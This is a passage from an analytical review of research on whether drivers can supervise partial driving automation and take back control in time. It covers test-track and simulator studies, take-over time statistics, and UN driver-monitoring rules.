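Most of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had trusted the car to deal with the object or had realised too late that it would not. One had been about to steer but held back because he thought the car would. On a seven-point scale, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the object. The drivers gave these ratings afterwards, so some who crashed may have reported high trust to explain to themselves why they had done nothing.

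A supervisor can therefore look at a hazard without expecting to have to act on it. Victor and colleagues draw on the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next and responds when a prediction turns out wrong. *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) applies this theory to driving. A manual driver who sees a stopped car knows that they have to brake. A supervisor may see the same car and predict that the system will brake. Nothing contradicts that prediction until the system should have started braking.

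By the time a driver notices that the system hasn't braked, it may be too late to avoid a crash. In the motorway example, a car travelling at 120 km/h has to start braking about 1.9 seconds before impact. If the driver is used to the system starting at 2.5 seconds and waits for it, that leaves about 0.6 seconds to notice that it hasn't braked and press the pedal.

Wiggerich mentions another mechanism, the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help in an emergency when somebody else could. For a supervising driver, the automated system is, in a sense, always that somebody else. Either mechanism would support ETSC's objection that a camera cannot detect what drivers are thinking.

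Some of the paper's evidence doesn't fully fit its subtitle, *Incorrect Prediction Despite Eyes on Threat and Hands on Wheel*. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash, so inattention probably contributed. The clearest support for the theory comes from the five drivers who hit the bag in the second experiment, all of whom kept their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. But four of them said they hadn't perceived the bag until the car in front swerved, so they may have looked without seeing it, rather than seen it and expected their own car to act.

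The setting may also have encouraged people to do nothing. Two test leaders sat in the car, there was no other traffic, and some of those who crashed said hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. No one faced the same object while driving manually, so it is unclear how many of the 28% would have hit it anyway.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a favourable safety rating. Of the 76 drivers, 28% crashed, which is compatible with a true crash rate of about 19% to 39%. Any rate in that range would put the event in C3, the worst of ISO's controllability classes. A manufacturer that assumes C1 for a similar error would need good reasons to think its customers will do better than Volvo's employees did after half an hour of training.

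### Silent failures

The undetected bag and the undetected car were both silent failures, since the automated car gave no warning. The second experiment also included a different kind of failure, in which the car slowly drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes. Six of the 16 drivers let it drift, and it returned by itself after 8 to 18 seconds. Even after this, five of the 16 drivers hit the bag 15 minutes later.

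Nkusi and colleagues studied the effects of repeated use. They had 45 people supervise a simulated 25-minute city commute five times, with one or two days between drives. The hands-free system warned drivers who looked away for more than five seconds at a time, or for a total of ten seconds in any 30. Drivers had a phone holder and a tablet with videos within reach.

About 19 minutes into the last drive, the car did not respond to a 10 km/h speed limit sign or the construction barrier beyond it. The display still showed the automation as active. At 30 km/h, a driver had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barrier, which was ample time for an attentive driver to react.

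The system had worked perfectly until then for 22 of the participants. The other 23 had encountered five situations it couldn't handle in every drive, such as left turns or heavy rain, where the system alerted them to take over and switched off four seconds later.

| In the last drive | No earlier limits (22 drivers) | Five announced limits per drive (23 drivers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervened before reaching the sign | 3 | 8 |
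| Came within 1.5 s of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Hit the barrier | 2 | 1 |

The group that had encountered the system's limits reacted significantly faster. With groups this small, the differences in near misses and collisions could easily be due to chance. Still, it is worrying that three of 45 people hit a conspicuous barrier at city speed after only four commutes with little or no trouble, despite a driver monitoring system based on current European requirements.

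### What people do on ordinary roads

Experiments can expose every participant to a failure, but failures are so rare in ordinary driving that researchers there mostly film what drivers do between them. They look for at least three behaviours, which don't always occur together: taking the hands off the wheel, doing a secondary task and looking away from the road. A driver can watch the road closely with both hands off the wheel, which hands-free cars allow, and can talk on the phone without looking away. Typing a message takes the eyes off the road and is probably the worst of these examples, even with one hand on the wheel.

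The best evidence on how habits change comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Reagan and colleagues (2021) followed drivers for four weeks in cars with partial automation. Their 2025 paper, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, reported on further field trials. According to Nkusi and colleagues' summary of the findings, drivers became more likely over the weeks to be distracted and to take their hands off the wheel while using the system on limited-access roads.

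These trials follow the same people over time, which avoids the objection that easily distracted drivers may be more likely to buy such cars. Their weakness is that they used systems from 2017, and many newer ones track the driver's eyes.

Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich found a similar contrast between groups in a 2019 Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. People who owned cars with partial automation were more likely to do something distracting when it was on than when it was off, while drivers who had borrowed such cars for a few weeks were less likely to. This fits the idea that people start out wary and relax with experience, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

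The Massachusetts Institute of Technology has collected a very large set of recordings of people driving with assistance. Morando and colleagues (2021) used them to show that drivers' glances away from the road were longer when Tesla's Autopilot was on than when it was off. According to Nkusi and colleagues, nobody had yet published an analysis of the recordings that focused on how drivers change with repeated use. Gaspar and Carney (2019) ran a separate naturalistic study of gaze, but it had only ten drivers.

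These field studies cover eyes, hands and secondary tasks, though no single measure captures all three. The laboratory studies cover less. Greenlee and colleagues mainly measured how often and how quickly people detected hazards, along with workload and stress. Victor and colleagues measured eyes and hands but did not allow phones in the first experiment. Nkusi and colleagues recorded hand positions but report only gaze in their paper. None of these measures shows whether a driver expects to have to act, which may matter most.

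### Evidence that people cope

Some supervisors do stay attentive. In 2019, Fridman and colleagues at MIT examined Tesla owners' behavior around the moments when they switched Autopilot off, and concluded that these drivers remained functionally vigilant, meaning attentive enough to respond when it mattered. The study deserves weight because it observed owners on real roads. But it sampled moments when drivers took over, so it largely leaves out those when they should have taken over but didn't.

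By the simplest measure, drivers' monitoring didn't get worse over the five drives, although Nkusi and colleagues had expected it to. Both groups looked away from the road about 20% of the time throughout. Individual glances seemed to get longer, but the researchers didn't test this statistically, and the trend partly reversed in the last drive for the group without limits. Warnings from the monitoring system may have kept down the total time drivers spent looking away.

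Vigilance doesn't always decline, either. In a 2014 study by Szalma and colleagues, people watched for targets while moving through a realistic three-dimensional scene, and their performance stayed steady. Vigilance did decline in Greenlee's simulator, where the scenes also moved, so movement alone doesn't prevent the decline, but a varied road might.

Drivers also choose when to use assistance. If they use it mainly on clear motorways in good weather, they may look away more because the driving is easy, whether or not the car is steering. Comparing all driving with the system on to all driving with it off would then exaggerate the system's effect. This selection does not explain the IIHS findings very well, unless drivers also moved to easier roads as the weeks went by. The driver's duty to judge the conditions is still an important safeguard, because choosing them carefully reduces the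 number of errors the driver has to catch and could partly make up for weak supervision.

The claim that assistance makes drivers less tired is plausible for long journeys, and if so, drivers may be in better condition when they have to take over. A meta-analysis that Wiggerich cites found that higher levels of automation generally reduced workload and improved routine performance, but people handled failures worse. However, Greenlee's participants reported high workload and stress after 40 minutes of doing nothing but monitoring.

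The two findings may be compatible. Watching carefully for an error that rarely comes is hard work, and people can make it easier by watching less. So a driver who finds partial automation relaxing may be relaxed because they are no longer supervising it properly. Too little activity can also make people sleepy. Three of the 30 drivers in Victor's first experiment reported extreme sleepiness, all within half an hour, but the experiment had no comparison with manual driving, so it is impossible to say how many would have been sleepy anyway.

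### Does greater reliability make supervision worse?

There are good theoretical reasons to expect people to supervise a reliable system poorly. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year with a system that makes one serious error per 100,000 km will encounter an error about once every seven years. In between, they learn on every trip to see supervision as unnecessary, and glancing at the phone has no consequences. Drivers with an unreliable system are regularly reminded to pay attention and get practice at intervening.

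The evidence is consistent with the principle that people supervise a system less well when it is more reliable, but it is less direct than confident statements of the principle suggest. The meta-analysis of 18 studies in aviation, process control and similar fields compared degrees of automation, meaning how much of the task the machine did, and a machine can do more without being more reliable. The 1993 cockpit experiment examined how consistent the automation was. Victor and colleagues used one highly reliable system and did not compare it with a less reliable one.

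Nkusi and colleagues come closer, because they varied how often the system reached its limits. But they recruited the two groups several months apart instead of assigning people at random, and the group that would meet the limits trusted the system less even before its first full drive. That group also got practice in taking over and reminders that the system was imperfect, either of which could explain why it reacted faster. The experiment also concerns limits that the system announced, so it doesn't support making a system that has more silent errors.

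It is fairly well established that people supervise a system less well after it has performed well for a while. How much worse they get as errors become ten or a hundred times rarer is still unknown. A convincing study would randomly assign drivers to systems that differ only in how often they fail silently, let them drive for months, and then expose them all to the same failure. Such a study would be slow, and probably unethical on public roads.

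Drivers may supervise a more reliable system less well without crashing more often, because it makes fewer errors for them to correct. Suppose drivers fail to correct 28% of a system's errors, as in Victor's experiments. That share can rise to at most 100%, which is about 3.6 times as high. A system that made a tenth as many errors would therefore be safer even if its drivers stopped watching altogether.

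The danger is greater when drivers start out as good supervisors. In the earlier lane-centring example, a tenfold improvement did not reduce uncorrected errors because drivers went from missing one error in a thousand to missing one in a hundred. If they had gone to missing one in twenty, the better system would have left five times as many errors uncorrected as the old one. Partial automation could therefore become more dangerous as it improves, until it is reliable enough to make up for the errors its drivers no longer catch.

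## How quickly and how well do drivers take back control?

Conditional automation avoids the supervision problem, but after a take-over request the driver has only a few seconds to go from answering an email to driving at motorway speed. If a car travelling at 120 km/h makes its request seven seconds before it would reach a broken-down vehicle, it is 233 metres away.

### What happens after the request

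The driver has to:

1. notice the request, which may be a sound, a vibration, a symbol on the dashboard or some combination;
2. look up from the email to the road;
3. put the phone down and return hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals;
4. understand the scene, including whether the next lane is free;
5. choose between braking and steering, and begin;
6. bring the car back to a steady speed and position in its lane.

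The steps overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while looking up. Drivers can also skip a step, for example by swerving without checking the mirror.

An ISO standard defines take-over time as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that researchers interpret the start of manual driving in two ways. Some measure until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others measure until the first deliberate input, often defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Returning the hands to the wheel is partly a reflex and takes about as long in an easy situation as in a hard one, so the first measure is weak evidence of whether the driver has understood the situation.

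The same driver's take-over time can range from about one second to 40, depending on which action marks the end of the take-over. In an experiment by Wandtner, described by Jarosch, Gold and colleagues in *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, drivers who had been typing on a mounted tablet had their hands on the wheel after 1.33 seconds on average. In an urgent situation, drivers typically make their first deliberate input after two to three seconds. Schwarz, in a conference paper published by NHTSA, cites data suggesting that drivers may need around 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car completely.

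### Five seconds or seven

In the influential early experiment *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) put 32 BMW employees in a simulated car that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. They told the participants the system was flawless and gave them a visual search task on a tablet. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside to reveal a crash in the lane, and the car sounded a take-over request. Half the drivers had five seconds before they would hit the crashed vehicles, and half had seven. The middle lane was free, but drivers had to check this themselves. Another group came upon the same crash while driving manually, with no alarm.

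| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to first braking input | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Average time to first steering input | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average time to first input of either kind | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
| Average peak acceleration after a take-over | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| The same for manual drivers | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given seven seconds instead of five took 0.8 seconds longer to act, which left them 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre. Three of the drivers given five seconds stopped in their lane or swerved onto the hard shoulder, although the middle lane was empty. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lane, so some of the successful take-overs could have ended in a collision if a car had been in the blind spot.

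Gold and colleagues conclude that less time produces faster but worse responses. The comparison between five and seven seconds is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the difference in acceleration was well within what chance could produce among 28 usable participants. The contrast with manual driving is clearer. Drivers in the seven-second group had about four seconds left when they first acted, enough to stop at a moderate 4 m/s² or to change lane gently, yet they generated three times the acceleration of the manual drivers. They seem to have acted before they knew how much room they had. (The manual groups contained only eight and five drivers, and those drivers had been watching the road all along.)

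Experiments since then have commonly used a time budget of seven seconds between the request to take back control and the point where the car can no longer cope. The original experiment is not evidence that seven seconds is enough, because its drivers still drove worse than people who had never handed over control.

### When there is no hurry

Most requests on real roads should be less urgent, such as a reminder that the motorway exit is coming up. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 simulator drivers to resume control when nothing was wrong and there was no deadline. The drivers either monitored the system or read until the request came. According to Jarosch and colleagues, the median take-over time was 4.6 seconds without reading and 6.1 seconds with it. Reading also made the times more variable.

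Drivers in this experiment took longer than those in most experiments with urgent take-overs, although their task was easier. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, put the difference at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds at the median, depending on what the driver was doing. A driver with no deadline can finish reading a sentence, put the magazine away, adjust the seat and check the mirrors before touching the controls. Take-over time therefore reflects what drivers choose to do as well as what they can do, and taking longer for these reasons is not poor performance.

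### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average take-over time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Participants near the lower end were braking for a conspicuous red stop sign, while those at the upper end had a 60-second countdown.

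The researchers analysed the data in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a device in their hands. This comes closest to showing cause and effect, because little else differs between the two groups. Second, they looked for correlations across all 520 averages, which uses more data but does not separate factors that tend to occur together. Third, they fitted a statistical model that estimates each factor's effect while holding the others constant and allows for some studies producing longer times than others. The model predicts an average take-over time of 2.15 seconds for its baseline case, an urgent situation in which the driver is doing a visual task with free hands, hears a request to take over and does not have to consider other traffic.

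| Change | Average difference within studies | Model's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More time available, or less urgency | +1.35 s | From 2.15 to 3.43 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | From 2.15 to 2.71 s |
| Doing a visual task, hands free | +0.29 s | From 1.95 to 2.15 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | From 2.15 to 2.58 s |
| Audible request | −1.41 s, compared with a visual one alone | From 2.66 to 2.15 s |
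| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s | Not included |

The two columns differ on handheld devices partly because the model's effects are percentages. A device adds 26% to the takeover time, or about half a second in an urgent situation and 0.9 seconds in a leisurely one. Each within-study figure also comes from four to 17 studies, and the figures for traffic and for visual-only requests come from four or five each.

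Zhang and colleagues attribute the handheld effect to the time drivers need to move their arms, which can be longer than the time they need to notice and understand the request. Other experiments support this. Jarosch and colleagues report that drivers who had their hands in a bag, feeling for shapes, changed lane about 0.7 seconds later than drivers without that task. The delay disappeared when drivers only had to brake, which they can do with their hands full.

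Sound and vibration work much better than a symbol, which drivers notice only if they are looking at it. In one experiment that Jarosch and colleagues report, drivers sometimes overlooked a purely visual request while busy with another visual task. The time it took for 95% of them to respond rose from 5.6 to 20.1 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car covers 670 metres in 20.1 seconds.

Age had no consistent effect, even though the within-study comparisons included groups with average ages of 23 and 67. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't need to, or by getting less absorbed in other tasks. However, in one 2018 experiment that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who were reading took 0.7 seconds longer than younger ones.

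In the model, drivers using partial automation, who are supposed to be watching, took over about half a second faster than those using conditional automation. However, most of the studies asked drivers to take over, and a driver supervising partial automation may have to notice a failure without being alerted.

Later work has added detail to these findings without changing them much. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, found that tasks that involve looking, thinking and using the hands lengthen take-over times more than tasks that involve only looking and thinking. Typing a message is therefore likely to delay a driver more than reading one. The effects of purely mental load are less predictable. In one experiment, people on the phone braked faster than people doing nothing, perhaps because the conversation kept them alert.

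### Drivers use the time they are given

The effect of the time budget makes all these averages hard to interpret. Liang and colleagues list several experiments that tried more than one budget, including those by Dogan, by Huang and Pitts, by Shahini and by Wu:

| Experiment | Budgets tested | Average take-over times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dogan (2021) | 4 and 8 s | 2.28 and 2.80 s |
| Huang and Pitts (2022) | 4 and 7 s | 1.75 and 1.79 s |
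| Shahini (2023) | 5, 8 and 10 s | 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 s |
| Wu (2024) | 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s |

Drivers who have more time to take over usually take slightly longer to do so. In Wu's experiment, 12 extra seconds lengthened the average take-over by one second and left the other 11 for the manoeuvre. A longer time budget therefore improves safety, even though it makes drivers look slower. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues advise against treating a short average take-over time as a design goal in itself and prefer longer-range sensors.

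Part of the pattern comes from how researchers measure take-over time. A driver who has three seconds before a collision cannot record a take-over time of four seconds, because the car crashes first. Researchers generally leave drivers who never responded out of the average, so short time budgets exclude the slowest responses and make the average look faster.

For both reasons, 2.72 seconds is a poor estimate of how long drivers need. Some of the drivers measured were rushing, and others were taking their time. If drivers respond in two seconds when they have only three, a designer can't conclude that two seconds is enough, because a hurried response may be inadequate.

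### A fast take-over can be a bad one

Take-over quality is harder to measure than take-over time. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in use, from peak acceleration to heart rate, and no agreed standard for combining them. Indicators can also conflict. Some researchers consider it good if the time to collision never falls very low, but others point out that a driver can achieve this by braking abruptly. Like unwanted automatic braking, this endangers the vehicle behind.

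An experiment that records only response times can miss effects on how well drivers take over. Jarosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers who had been watching a video or reading news on a central display took over about as quickly as drivers with nothing to do, but then steered less accurately. Takeover requests that indicate where the hazard is do not make drivers respond sooner on average, but Zhang and colleagues think they could still help drivers respond correctly.

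Liang and colleagues propose that quality first rises with the time budget and then slowly falls, because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm or find it annoying. The rise is well supported, but there is much less evidence for the fall, and they offer the curve as a starting point for research. They also estimate that drivers need a buffer of about six seconds after their first input, which they calculate by subtracting average take-over times from the budgets that various studies recommend. That estimate depends on which budgets the studies tested. In eight of the 11 experiments they list, the recommended budget was the only one tested, the longest tested, or longer than any tested, so the ideal value could well be higher.

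They propose an adaptive budget, in which the car predicts how long the current driver will need and adds a buffer. This could work well for a motorway exit, whose location is known minutes in advance. It helps less when a stationary vehicle comes into sensor range 233 metres ahead, because the car cannot request a takeover before it has detected the problem. The car could drive more slowly whenever the driver is absorbed in something, since at 80 km/h it would take 10.5 seconds to cover those 233 metres.

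### Simulators and real roads

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. Of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis, three took place on roads and two on test tracks (Martens and Zhang, 2020, *Transition from automated to manual driving*). Drivers can't get hurt in a simulator, so they may respond with less urgency than they would on a road.

In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) measured how quickly 12 drivers took back control of a Tesla Model S using Autopilot on the M40 and M42 motorways in England. An experimenter in the back seat triggered non-urgent take-over requests on a tablet beside the instruments. The median take-over time was 3.08 seconds, compared with 4.56 seconds for 26 drivers in a simulator, apparently the same ones as in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment.

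Other differences between the simulator and motorway drives could have contributed to the 1.5-second difference. To take over in the simulator, drivers had to press a button on a screen in the centre console, whereas in the Tesla they could brake, steer or push a stalk. The motorway drivers had extra training and a safety driver beside them, and knew that they were responsible for a real car. Requests to switch between manual and automated driving also came every 30 to 45 seconds, so drivers were unlikely to have forgotten about them.

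Eriksson and colleagues nevertheless consider simulators a good guide to relative differences, because times in the two settings correlated strongly. But they sorted each set of times from shortest to longest before correlating them, and almost any two sets of numbers correlate strongly after that. The result therefore shows little more than that the two distributions have a similar shape.

Other results from real cars vary even more:

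| Setting | What the driver was doing | Take-over time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's prototypes on public roads | Professional test drivers, monitoring | 0.84 s on average |
| English motorways, Tesla | No other task | 3.08 s (median) |
| Real roads, hidden human driver | Playing Tetris on a mounted screen | 3.5 s on average |
| Same method | Reading a printed magazine | 5.0 s on average |
| Same method | Searching a bag on the back seat | 5.1 s on average |

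In the last three rows, from experiments that Jarosch and colleagues summarise, a hidden person drove the car while the participants treated it as automated. None of the requests to take back control was urgent. The driver's activity seems to matter more than whether the road was real or simulated. Test drivers paid to watch for trouble respond in under a second, but it would be a mistake to expect the same of a commuter reading a magazine.

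On Swedish test tracks, many drivers supervising near-perfect assistance hit an object that the car had not reacted to (see "Can people supervise a system that rarely fails?"). Fewer drivers crashed when a car that drove unsupervised issued a take-over request before the same kind of event. A request makes it clear that the driver must respond, but the car can only issue one in time if it detects the problem early enough.

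### How many drivers take too long?

A safety limit cannot be based on the average takeover time, because the drivers who crash are mostly the slow ones. Estimating how many drivers are slow requires the spread of individual times. The 1.45-second standard deviation in the large meta-analysis measures how much the averages of different experiments varied, not how much individual drivers varied. Liang and colleagues report means and standard deviations of individual drivers' times. In one urgent scenario in moderately busy traffic, younger drivers with no other task took 3.32 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.44 seconds.

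Take-over times are skewed, with many near the average and a long tail of slow ones. A common way to model this, and an assumption here, is a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow the familiar bell curve. For a mean m and a standard deviation s, the parameters are:

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln m − σ²/2

That gives σ = 0.415 and μ = 1.114. The share of drivers who need longer than a time T is 1 − Φ((ln T − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For T = 7 seconds, the expression in brackets is 2.0, and the share is 2.3%. The same calculation for two other groups in the review gives:

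| Drivers | Mean (standard deviation) | Over 5 s | Over 7 s | Over 10 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watching a video, urgent; request by sound, vibration and symbol | 1.95 s (1.07) | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Younger, no other task, busier traffic, urgent | 3.32 s (1.44) | 12% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Older, reading, light traffic, not urgent | 4.33 s (1.84) | 29% | 8% | 1.2% |

The last row probably overstates the danger, because some of those drivers took their time when they had no reason to hurry. The middle row is a better guide to an emergency. Its average of 3.32 seconds is less than half of a seven-second time budget, but about one driver in 44 would not have begun to act by the end of it.

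Drivers also have to act early enough. At 120 km/h on a dry road, a car has to start braking 1.85 seconds before it would hit the obstacle, so a driver given seven seconds' warning has to brake within about 5.15 seconds. Under the same assumptions, 10% of the drivers in the middle row would brake too late. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s² of braking, 33% would. Some of these drivers could still swerve.

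The choice of distribution greatly affects the estimated share of very slow drivers. With an ordinary bell curve, about two drivers in a million would take longer than ten seconds. With the log-normal curve, about two in a thousand would. Ten seconds matters because, under a UN rule quoted in slides by Eriksson, a car must wait at least that long after a takeover request before starting a minimal risk manoeuvre.

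Zhang and colleagues suggest that accidents may come from even rarer cases, such as take-over times beyond the 99.999th percentile. For the middle row, that percentile is about 18 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 600 metres. This number is unreliable, since experiments with a few dozen drivers provide almost no information about the slowest one in 100,000.

The true tail of take-over times may well be longer. On the English motorways, the middle half of the times spanned only 1.16 seconds, but the longest was 15.41 seconds. In the simulator, the longest was 25.75 seconds. A log-normal curve fitted to the middle of either set would produce such a long time less than once in 100 million requests, and the experiments included a few hundred at most. The drivers were told to respond only when they felt it was safe, so some of the long times may have been sensible waiting. Others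 could be lapses that no smooth curve describes, such as failing to notice the request.

Participants in these experiments are also likely to be faster than ordinary users, because they know someone is observing them and usually expect something to happen within the hour. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, and drivers respond about a second faster the second time. The owner of a real car may get a first urgent request after months without one. Drivers who had their eyes closed before the request took 1.2 seconds longer on average than alert ones, but this comes from very few studies. Drivers over 80 are largely missing from the data. Researchers also usually leave out anyone who does not respond at all, so the average take-over time does not account for drivers who have fallen fast asleep.

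## Does driver monitoring keep drivers ready to act?

A sleeping driver will not respond to a take-over request, and a driver who is reading a message will not see that partial automation has missed a stopped lorry. Carmakers address both problems mainly by monitoring drivers and warning those who seem inattentive. But the warning has to come early enough for the driver to act, and a driver who looks up in response may still not be ready to brake.

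### What the sensors can detect

The cheapest way to monitor drivers uses a sensor that the power steering already has. A thin metal bar in the steering column twists slightly when the driver turns the wheel, and the sensor measures the twist. A hand on the rim adds a small, irregular force, which the software treats as a sign that the driver is there. A light grip on a straight road adds almost no force, so the car may tell drivers to hold the wheel when they already are. Drivers can also pass the check by nudging the wheel occasionally, even if they read messages in between.

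A capacitive wheel has electrodes under the rim's covering. A hand on the rim changes their capacitance, so the car can detect a touch that exerts no force. This avoids many needless reminders to hold the wheel, although thick gloves may weaken the signal. But a driver with both hands on the wheel can still be watching a video on a mounted phone.

Cameras come closer to measuring attention. A small camera near the steering wheel or mirror films the driver's face under infrared light, so it also works at night. Software estimates head direction from features such as the nose and the corners of the eyes, and gaze from the pupil's position relative to the light's reflection on the eye. Software that tracks only head direction misses a driver who glances down at their lap without lowering their head. Tracking gaze is also imperfect. Sunglasses, the brim of a hat or a low sun can hide the eyes,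 and looking at a phone held at the top of the wheel can be hard to distinguish from looking at the road because the phone is only slightly lower in the driver's view.

UN Regulation 171 allows a partly automated car to rely on the driver's head posture when it cannot determine their gaze. If the car temporarily cannot use either to determine where the driver is looking, it must not leave its lane.

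Drowsiness is a separate problem, because sleepy drivers may be facing the road with their hands on the wheel. Many cars infer drowsiness from steering, since a tired driver tends to let the car drift and then correct sharply. When lane centring is steering, that clue largely disappears, and the car has to rely on other signs, such as how long the driver's eyelids stay closed. UN members voted 35 to none to adopt a new regulation on systems that detect fatigue and warn the driver, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026).

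### From the first reminder to the lock-out

Suppose a driver using partial automation at 120 km/h looks down at a phone while keeping one hand on the wheel. Regulation 171 sets the latest time for each response:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road, normally with a visual signal and a sound or vibration | 167 m |
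| 8 s | Repeat the request more intensely, always with a sound or vibration | 267 m |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take over the steering, or the steering and speed, immediately | 433 m |
| 18 s | Start bringing the car to a stop | 600 m |

A manufacturer may design the system to act sooner or skip stages. If the car then slows at a gentle 3 m/s², it stops after another 11 seconds and 185 metres, nearly 800 metres past the point where the driver looked down. A car that can change lanes by itself or after the driver confirms must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane on a motorway while stopping, if that is possible and safe.

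The limits for hands are looser. In the original regulation, the car must prompt a driver whose hands are off the wheel after five seconds, or after ten if it can confirm that the driver is looking at the road. It must add a sound or vibration within another ten seconds and begin to stop within ten seconds after that. A driver who watches the road with both hands in their lap could travel for 30 seconds, or a kilometre, before the car starts to stop.

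The manufacturer must also lock out drivers who are inattentive for long periods, at the latest when the car begins a second such stop. The driver then cannot switch the system on again until they next start the car.

These timings are too slow for the motorway example, where the broken-down car is three seconds away. A driver who looks down at that moment will hit it two seconds before their own car has to give its first reminder. The sequence works better for a driver who is asleep or absorbed in a film on an empty road, where travelling a few hundred metres more may not matter.

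Under the regulation, a driver who looks back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds may count as attentive again, which ends the warning. Someone who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and back for 0.2 would have their eyes off the road 96% of the time without reaching the five-second limit. UNECE requires manufacturers to have a strategy for these repeated glances, such as asking for a longer look at the road, but sets no limit on the total time spent looking away.

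The 2026 drafts would change what counts as looking away. At present, drivers count as visually disengaged when they look away from every area relevant to driving at that moment. The manufacturer defines these areas but cannot include the dashboard. A draft of May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would count the dashboard as a relevant area for up to three seconds. This seems reasonable for reading a speedometer, but if the five-second count begins only afterwards, a driver could look at the dashboard for eight seconds before getting a reminder.

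Other changes in the draft are stricter. The system could not start a manoeuvre if the driver had been disengaged for more than two seconds. Manufacturers would also have to assess changes in gaze direction, which might help the car identify a driver who is staring ahead without looking around. A parallel draft listed by GlobalAutoRegs would also revise the definition of visual disengagement in the original version of the regulation.

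### Do drivers pay more attention or learn the timing?

Reminders clearly affect where drivers look. In Volvo's test-track experiments, they largely stopped long glances away from the road, and most drivers held the wheel when prompted.

Drivers' behavior after weeks with such a system is less reassuring. In 2024 the IIHS published a study of 14 people who had never used Autopilot and who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Over more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of these warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough for the torque sensor to detect.

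Drivers usually responded to reminders within a few seconds, and warnings beyond the first stage became much rarer after the first week. But as the weeks passed, drivers were more likely to be doing something else, looking away or keeping both hands off the wheel in the seconds before and after a reminder. They seem to have learned how long they could ignore the road and what would stop the reminders. The sample was small. The car also monitored attention through the steering wheel, and drivers might have behaved differently with a camera tracking their eyes.

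A companion IIHS study followed 29 people in a Volvo S90 with partial automation and torque-based reminders. They were more likely to use their phones, eat or do other distracting things with the system on than when driving without it. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reminders, since the drivers might have been even more distracted without them.

### Shorter glances and faster responses

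Preventing long glances away from the road is useful even if drivers look away just as much in total. Suppose a stopped vehicle comes into view five seconds ahead of a car travelling at 120 km/h, and the system misses it. The driver has to brake at least 1.85 seconds before impact and takes one second to react after looking up, so they have to look up within 2.15 seconds of the vehicle coming into view.

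A driver who never looks away for more than two seconds will always stop in time. If every glance away lasts five seconds, a vehicle that appears during a glance will appear too early for the driver to stop in time in 57% of cases. A driver who spends a fifth of the journey on such glances will therefore fail to stop in about 11% of all events in which a vehicle appears. Limiting those glances to three seconds would reduce this to about 6%.

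The calculation assumes that anyone looking at the road will brake. Volvo's test-track experiments cast doubt on that, because 28% of the drivers who received reminders still hit the object. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the same 76 drivers in more detail, timing when each first showed surprise, put their hands back on the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers who crashed were generally later at every stage, and some never put their hands on the wheel.

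Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not change how they responded and made no measurable difference to how many crashed. This experiment is the closest available comparison between reminders for the eyes alone and reminders for the eyes and hands. With only 30 drivers in each group, the true effect of hands-on reminders could be anything from 16 percentage points fewer crashes to 29 points more. The experiment therefore can't rule out a substantial benefit, but it gives no reason to expect one.

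In the more recent simulator trial by Nkusi and colleagues, a few drivers hit the construction barrier despite warnings about looking away. Every driver in the trial was monitored, so it cannot show how many collisions the warnings prevented.

### How IIHS and Euro NCAP rate the safeguards

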